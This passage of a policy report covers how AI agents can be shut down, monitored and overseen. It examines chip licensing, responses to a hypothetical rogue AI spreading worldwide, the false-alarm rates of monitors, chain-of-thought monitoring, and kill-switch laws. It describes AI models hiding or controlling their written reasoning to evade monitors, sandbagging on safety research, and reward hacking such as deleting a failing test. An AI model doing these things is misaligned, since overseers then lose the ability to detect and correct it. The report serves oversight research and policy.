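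A budget meant to prevent large training runs may not be much use against an agent, which only has to run a finished model. Slowing chips down may not be much use either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND scheme in which chips with expired licences fall back to 1 percent of their performance. Ten thousand such chips would still have the combined computing capacity of 100 at full speed. The slowdown would ruin a training run but might leave enough capacity to run a model, so stopping an agent requires the chips to halt completely and soon.

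How soon a chip stops depends on how long each permission lasts. A chip with a monthly licence could run for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. Mark Nitzberg's suggestion of a message every minute would cut the delay to a minute, but it would also create many more chances for an accidental stop. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and one message in a million goes astray. The chips would need 144 million messages a day, so about 144 chips would stop by accident each day. With daily licences, the same error rate would stop about one chip every ten days.

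Designers could have each chip stop only after it misses three messages in a row. This would nearly eliminate the stray stops if messages were lost independently, and would add only two minutes to the delay. But if the authority's own transmitter failed for ten minutes, all 100,000 chips would still stop together, along with every other chip that relied on the same signal.

By late 2026, parts of this existed, but there was no sign of a working system for AI chips. That September, Nitzberg told Hall that a kill switch for AI was "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as evidence that licensing can work commercially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a firmware update, a change to the low-level software that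 controls a chip, might add operating licences to current AI chips. Somebody could deliver each licence on a physical drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers hardware controls more robust than firmware but slower to introduce. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones.

A central signal would also be an attractive target. An attacker who stole the key that signs the licences could keep a dangerous system running after the authority had decided to stop it, and one who merely blocked the licences could shut down computing at hospitals, banks and anywhere else that depended on them. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, calls mandatory kill switches in general a security risk. The worry is reasonable for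 a single worldwide signal, but much weaker for a switch that one company keeps for its own servers.

Splitting the key would reduce the danger. If a licence needed signatures from any three of five independent authorities, a thief with one key couldn't issue it, and two authorities could go offline without stopping the chips. But a deliberate shutdown would also be harder, because three authorities would have to refuse to sign. One person could also no longer fully check a system with so many keys, circuits and member countries.

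### Local and worldwide shutdown

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cutoff probably trivial, had already looked at the opposite extreme, a hypothetical AI system that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system.

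A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. By Vermeer's estimate, the pulse from each explosion is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Metal siding on a building without windows can reduce the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The explosions would probably damage the electricity grid badly, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also take the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

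Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no single organisation controls it. One approach is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct data between networks, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, so this looks more practical. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names are mainly for people's convenience.

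Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. The internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

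The AI tools look better than the other options, although they are the most speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. It might have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But to win, it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch in the first kind of tool, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

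Vermeer deliberately kept the study narrow, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to data centers and requiring each option to work without lengthy negotiation between countries. His poor ratings therefore show that no government has a single dependable way to shut down a widely distributed system, and that the crude options would do enormous harm. They don't show that people could never stop such a system. The one relatively promising option isn't a simple measure, because it would require an advanced AI system.

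Besides preventing such a crisis, he himself recommends planning with other countries so that each can act quickly on its own territory. A worldwide shutdown would then consist of many local ones. Each country would need to know which buildings to look in and whom to call, and to decide beforehand what to do about the generators.

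## Noticing a problem in time

Cutting off an AI, whether by revoking a password or disconnecting a building, helps only once somebody knows to do it. More elaborate monitoring can detect subtler problems than a plain log can, but it costs more and operators have to take more on trust.

### From logs to written reasoning

A log of usage and network traffic is the simplest kind of monitoring. It records which account made each request, how much computing power the request used and which outside addresses it contacted. Computers keep most of these records anyway, so most of the work is reading them. Logs help only if misbehavior produces unusual entries and someone reads them soon enough. If an engineer reads the log at nine each morning, an agent that misbehaves at ten will go unnoticed for 23 hours.

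A fixed alarm can alert people to a problem immediately. Someone writes a rule in advance, such as one that messages the security team whenever a test machine opens an outside connection, and a program compares every event with it. The program costs almost nothing to run, and one person can check the rule. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the problem and describe it in a way that excludes ordinary work. An alarm for deleted files would go off all day at a company whose agents routinely delete temporary files.

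In a spot check, a person reads a sample of what the agent did and can notice things that nobody foresaw. This takes a lot of skilled time, since a reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check only 240 in an eight-hour day. Spot checks also work only if harmful actions are common enough to turn up in the sample and the reviewer recognises them.

A second AI model can check every action an AI agent takes. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code, so they no longer have to approve each step. The second model looks for anything irreversible, destructive or out of bounds. According to 9to5Mac's *PSA*, the check uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and Anthropic stopped billing for them. Broader monitoring can take much more computing power. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its model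 GPT-6 Astra, at what the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost". In both cases, operators depend on a model whose judgement they can't fully check, so this is already sophisticated oversight. They also assume that a harmful action looks harmful from the outside.

The second model can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, known as the chain of thought. The text already exists, so the only added work is reading it. It may show why an agent did something, which the actions alone often don't. For example, a flaw in a program looks the same whether the agent put it there by mistake or on purpose. This monitoring depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters, in language the monitor can follow. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its reasoning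 monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

### Nine real alerts and 10,000 false ones

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 1,100 is real. This happens even though the monitor classifies 99.9 percent of all actions correctly, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by a million to one.

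At that rate, automatically halting an agent on each alert would interrupt about 10,000 harmless jobs a day, and halting the whole service would take it down roughly every nine seconds. Staff would soon make the monitor less sensitive or disconnect it.

Many more false alarms are acceptable when the automatic response is milder. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful if having the model try again takes few resources. Claude Code works roughly this way. When the checking model blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer route or ask permission, and after repeated blocks the user goes back to approving steps by hand.

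Having people review the alerts would also take a lot of labor. At two minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real one every four or five working days, after dismissing more than a thousand false ones. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders could work only for a small, urgent class of alerts. Its system ranks alerts by priority and pages the security team only for the top class, so the ranking has to be right as well.

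Such a monitor is still useful. If the same reviewers read 10,000 actions chosen at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the ten harmful ones. The 10,000 alerts contain nine of them. The monitor therefore makes the reviewers' time about 900 times more productive, even though nearly everything they read is still harmless.

The table shows what happens when the numbers change. The monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions throughout.

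| Harmful actions per 10 million | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 9 | about 10 | about half |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | about 10,000 | about half |

The last row is a reason to be careful with test results. Researchers who test a monitor usually include plenty of harmful actions, because otherwise they would have almost nothing to measure. Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so the same monitor's alerts may be mostly right in the test and nearly all wrong in practice.

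A second check can remove many false alerts. If another monitor examined all 10,009 alerts, confirmed 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the others, reviewers would receive about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones. But this assumes the two monitors make different mistakes. Yang found that AI judges missed many of the same cases, and they may well share false alarms too.

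The example also slightly understates how well monitors work, because it treats each harmful action as a separate event. A break-in usually takes many steps. A monitor with an independent 50 percent chance of catching each of five steps would miss all five about 3 percent of the time, though it might catch only the last one, too late to prevent the damage.

### How well people oversee machines

Someone who reviews hundreds of false alerts a day may stop reading them properly. Researchers call this alert fatigue, and much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 such warnings at a hospital in Medina and found that doctors had overridden 92.2 percent of them. The problem doesn't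 seem to go away with familiarity. A long-running study included in the systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* found that overrides of allergy alerts at two large academic medical centers rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave, for 33 percent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1 percent, they said they would adjust the dose. But the study counted the reasons doctors entered, and a tired doctor might pick whichever one closes the window fastest.

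Similar evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also have approved most of them. But according to Hyrax, Anthropic's data also show that users reject 39 percent of the longer plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read the plans but approve the individual requests with little scrutiny. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach. Anthropic says its automated check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since users of the automated check also get more work done.

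People can also trust a machine's advice too much, which is called automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The second error is especially troublesome for monitoring, because a reviewer may take the absence of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.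 The experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs, and a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust.

How well people catch an AI system's mistakes seems to depend heavily on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. It also reports that showing them the system's explanation doesn't consistently help and can increase their trust in wrong answers. If this carries over to AI agents, people will oversee them least reliably on difficult work, where oversight is most needed.

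Some newer studies are more encouraging. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than incorrect advice and generally trusted their own judgement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. So the best overseers seem to be specialists who care about the result. A company may be able to hire such people, but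 they would have to keep caring even after many false alerts.

Many laws rely on human oversight of algorithms. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms, when people mostly cannot. Green argued that requiring a human overseer can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and gives its makers someone else to blame. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. In a 2025 interview reported by the Ford School at the University of Michigan, he added that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

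The European Union's AI Act partly answers this criticism. Article 14 says that providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the law names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). But awareness helps little if the overseer still has two minutes per case. Green's critique was also about officials who use algorithms to make decisions about people, which is a much harder job than noticing a crude signal such as a forbidden connection. That difference doesn't help a reviewer who is looking for a subtle flaw in code.

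Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that agents make the problem worse over time. People who hand over their work get less practice at it and lose some of the skill they need to judge the agent's results. The paper calls for developers to design agents around what an overseer can follow, and for employers to counteract the loss of skill. It is a position paper, so it doesn't show that these remedies would be enough.

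Green's demand for evidence is fairly easy to apply to a company's own reviewers. The company can slip known harmful actions into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as a plant tests its shutdown valves. It would then have a measured detection rate instead of an assumption that a person is watching.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could relieve human reviewers of the hardest part of their job, guessing what the agent was trying to do. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Britain's AI Security Institute and several other organisations recommended this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it might not last.

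The method works because of how most current models compute. Models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. They can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as text and reading it again. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning at some point, much as most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. People can read this reasoning by default because models learn from human writing.

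Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write down from reasoning that it only tends to write down. If a harmful plan is too difficult for a model to work out without writing, some of its reasoning must appear in the text, although that part might look innocent. On easier tasks, monitoring depends on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down anyway. Models have often been surprisingly open about their intentions, writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a fault in a test. One reason is that developers have mostly rewarded models for their final answers rather than their reasoning, so there was little pressure to make the reasoning look good.

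Several ordinary development decisions could stop people from spotting problems by reading a model's reasoning. Long training that rewards only correct answers may let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Training the reasoning to look harmless may teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while still behaving the same way. Rewarding attractive final answers can have a similar effect indirectly, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. Some newer designs also let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, without writing it down.

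One kind of test measures whether a model can control its written reasoning. Researchers give it a problem along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't follow the instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low scores across leading models. But in September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As Davies and Bearman point out, a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

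OpenAI also measured more directly what a monitor could learn. Astra performed a task without being asked to hide anything, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done after seeing only its reasoning, only its actions, or everything. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks in the tests. Across these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

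Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could handle this way might have become about ten times longer. This undermines the strongest argument for the method, since a growing number of tasks no longer require written reasoning.

Other companies have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but the model's reasoning remained legible, and it was no better at controlling that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models reliably. Davies and Bearman want all of them to publish the same five indicators, including how readable the reasoning is and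 how many harmful actions the monitor misses, and to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text.

The decline may be hard to avoid, because it seems to come partly from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text more accurately after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning. It predicts that monitoring through reasoning will become harder as models grow more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the same relationship. In early December the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

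However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training a model to be easier to monitor improved results, even for models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It is still unknown whether the improvement survives further training. Jordan Taylor of the AI Security Institute led a study of oversight based on 25 expert interviews. Taylor's personal view was that oversight in 2026 was "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but that this might be the easy period.

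How much people would lose if they could no longer read an AI's reasoning depends on the kind of trouble. OpenAI expects that in many severe cases, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor that sees only actions to catch them. An agent that deliberately does poor work on safety research is much harder to catch, because its actions look like those of an agent that isn't very good at the job. Fixed alarms and logs may be enough for someone worried mainly about destructive actions. To catch deliberately poor work without readable reasoning, people would need some other way to learn what the agent was trying to do, such as examining its internal computations.

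## Deciding to shut down: authority and cost

A monitor can warn that an agent is doing something dangerous, but unless shutdown is automatic, a person has to order it. The case for simple measures depends on someone doing so. That person needs the authority to give the order and has to accept the losses it causes, often before knowing whether the danger is real.

### Building a switch and using it

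Companies can already buy a shutdown mechanism. Scribner describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

A shutdown switch can cost a company far more to use than to build. Michael Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a switch, even one that is trivial to build. A shutdown interrupts the company's operations and gives its competitors an advantage. Mark Nitzberg added that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they have all the information.

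Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost a company $100 million and its customers another $100 million. If the alarm is real, the shutdown would prevent $10 billion of damage. Counting everyone's losses, the company should shut down if the chance that the alarm is real is above 2 percent.

But the company may not have to pay for all the damage. If it would pay only $1 billion, shutting down makes financial sense for the company only when the chance of that damage exceeds 10 percent. If it would also lose customers worth another $400 million by shutting down, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Managers who care about more than the company's finances may act sooner, but they would have to justify the loss to their investors.

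False alarms make the decision harder. In the earlier monitoring example, only about 1 alert in 1,100 was real, which is too few to justify shutting down the whole service even if the company counted everyone's losses. Pausing only the agent that set off the alert would still be worthwhile if it cost less than about $9 million, and it would usually cost far less. So people are much more likely to use a switch that can stop one agent than a switch that can only stop everything.

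### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's June 12 letter, which ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

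The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its built-in restrictions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

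Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days of dispute. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that Mythos 5 returned only for about 100 vetted American institutions.

British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. CEPA, a think tank, argued that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. Maldonado expected customers to spread their work across several suppliers and hesitate before using the most capable American models in critical operations. Chinese developers of open-weight models stood to gain, because anyone can download the weights and no American authority can recall the models.

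This is good evidence that a company will obey an order it disagrees with, and can do so quickly when the model runs on servers it controls. It is weaker evidence about a loss of control, because the government feared misuse by people, and nobody suggested that the models were hiding or copying themselves. The episode also fits Vermeer's point about incentives, since the company withdrew its models only when the government made it. But if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, its reluctance was sensible and the shutdown was an expensive false alarm.

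### Who can order a stop today

A company can shut down a model on its own servers without anyone else's permission. Officials who want to shut down someone else's model have less authority than the June shutdown suggests.

Commerce most likely relied on export-control regulations, which let it immediately require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a letter. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal basis was plausible. But these controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical that the existing rules cover access to a model.

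Even if the courts accepted this use of export controls, it would be a poor way to stop a rogue agent. The June order shut the models down for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't identify its foreign users. A company that could identify them might have kept serving Americans. Restricting foreign customers would also do little about an American company's agent that was already attacking American hospitals.

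Officials have even less authority to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Heatmap explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility and weren't written for a building whose computers could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

The main federal emergency power over the grid is meant for connecting electricity supply, and it doesn't obviously let officials disconnect a customer. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or emergency. The department used it to keep Michigan's Campbell power plant connected after regulators had decided the grid didn't need it.

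That leaves the courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider a realistic route. A judge could order the data center's operator to switch off the servers. In urgent cases, American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But the government would still need a legal claim, convincing evidence and a defendant who controls the machine. In the Brown team's example, the agent's owner might believe the false logs and honestly tell the judge that nothing is wrong.

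### Laws and proposals

By December 2026, legislators and governments had considered several ways to require a shutdown mechanism or to let officials order its use.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it | Law since 2024; original application date August 2026, with a postponement proposed in November 2025 |
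| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to shut them down fully | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers must be able to slow or stop a model; Homeland Security may order them to do so | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| Federal AI Emergency Button Act | An emergency stop for AI systems | A senator blocked fast passage in September 2026; a House bill of the same name followed; not law |
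| Federal Stop Rogue AI Act | The national standards institute must develop standards for controlling agents | Introduced in September 2026; not law |
| California's 2026 order and recommendations | Experts advise on independent oversight and an emergency shutoff | Recommendations published in November 2026; no shutoff requirement yet |
| United Kingdom | None | The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 |

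Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to halt a "high-risk" system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding agent may not be covered. The article doesn't specify when the overseer must stop the system. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

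California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism two years before Congress considered the idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have needed this capability before training began, and it had to cover only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

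Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order on September 18, 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for AI. The proposals under consideration would require companies to build an emergency shutoff and let independent experts check their safety claims. On November 18, Newsom released wide-ranging recommendations. According to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), he promoted a kill switch as a way to stop dangerous releases.

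The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. These companies would have to be able to suspend one account, cut off all users or shut the system down, and would have 15 days to report an incident.

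The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after deciding that an incident had occurred. Incidents would include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The government would verify the shutdown through audits, inspections or technical records.

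The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The maximum fine would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But the company in the earlier example, which would lose $100 million a day by shutting down, would save money by paying the fine. The bill would also let the Attorney General sue, so the government might end up in court anyway.

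Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. In their example, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model. The firm would probably fall below the bill's $500 million threshold, and the developer, which might be covered, has no control over the firm's copy. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule. The bill also seems not to cover a model that a company uses only internally.

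The definition of an incident excludes events that happen during structured testing. This makes sense when researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But if an agent escaped from a test and attacked an outside company, lawyers might have to argue about whether the exclusion still applied.

In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed, but this is little evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

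A national law can't easily reach systems that run abroad, which is a particular problem for countries that rely on foreign models. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the British government's refusal, and its headline quoted a version of this argument, that "super intelligences" created in the United States would steamroll Britain anyway. A British switch could still stop systems running in British data centers.

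### The case against shutdown powers

A government might use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting when it received the June order. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment, but without a published standard, outsiders had little way to tell. Earlier in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

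The AI Kill Switch Act sets a clear threshold of ten deaths for an incident, but it also counts a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines very broadly. The definition includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably fits. The bill requires a proportionate response, so such a mistake shouldn't lead to a full shutdown, but a hostile official could use it as a pretext to intervene. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified, who would order it and what it would turn off.

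Officials acting in good faith can also make mistakes. According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence verbally in June and settled the dispute through private letters, without publishing what triggered the order or what ended it. Maldonado wants companies to receive written notice, a chance to fix the problem, clear deadlines and a way to appeal. Before restricting an American model, the government should also have to show that the dangerous capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

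These protections suit a dispute about misuse better than an emergency involving an agent. If other models can find the same software flaws, withdrawing one may achieve little. But if a particular agent is breaking into hospital computer systems, the existence of similar models elsewhere is no reason to leave it running, and officials cannot give its owner two weeks to repair it. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but it is difficult to settle who should decide whether a risk is credible.

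Legal mandates, like licensed chips, raise concerns about attackers. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares the AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip of the 1990s that would have let the US government decode private communications. It recommends mandatory testing by simulated attackers, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead.

The comparison doesn't fit this bill well, because the government would order the company to use its own controls rather than hold a key or operate a switch itself. Anthropic showed in June that a company may already have such controls. An attacker could still forge an order or take over the account of an employee with authority to stop the model, so the company would need to check orders and those accounts carefully. Liability rules could also make a company more willing to shut a model down. In the earlier example, making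 the company pay for all $10 billion of damage would lower its threshold for shutting down from 10 percent to 1 percent, before counting customers lost to rivals.

### Deciding before an emergency

People can make some of the hardest decisions before anything goes wrong. Eran Kahana, the Stanford researcher, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. A policy could name an employee who may stop an agent without asking the sales department, and protect that employee from punishment for a false alarm raised in good faith.

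Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different plans for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control. If several companies' agents start reacting to one another faster than people can follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them and then reset quickly. American stock exchanges similarly pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, except late in the trading day. If an agent works against its operators, people would take a series of deliberate steps and keep them in force until they had verified that the danger was over. The first steps would be monitoring the agent more closely and isolating it, and the last could include shutting down critical infrastructure.

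A company might slow a model down, disable one capability or return to an earlier version before shutting it down completely. Graded steps like these let people act on weaker evidence, because the early ones are less disruptive. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring this approach. But if an agent is resisting, slow escalation gives it time to prepare for the next step, so plans need to let people skip steps.

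Thresholds are harder to set for AI than for a stock market, which has one public index that everyone accepts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts would list the observable signs that might precede a loss of control, then watch for them. Some signs can be fairly precise, such as an agent gaining access to its own weights without permission. Others, such as an agent concealing an intention, would require people to interpret evidence during an emergency.

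RAND has also worked on preparing for such emergencies. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, Somani and colleagues emphasise advance preparation and coordination among the many parties involved in their 2025 framework. In a second 2025 RAND paper, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and concentrate on the institutions and rules that governments need first. In the Brown example, such preparation would mean that the developer, the firm using the model and the data center's operator had already agreed whom to call and who would switch off the servers.

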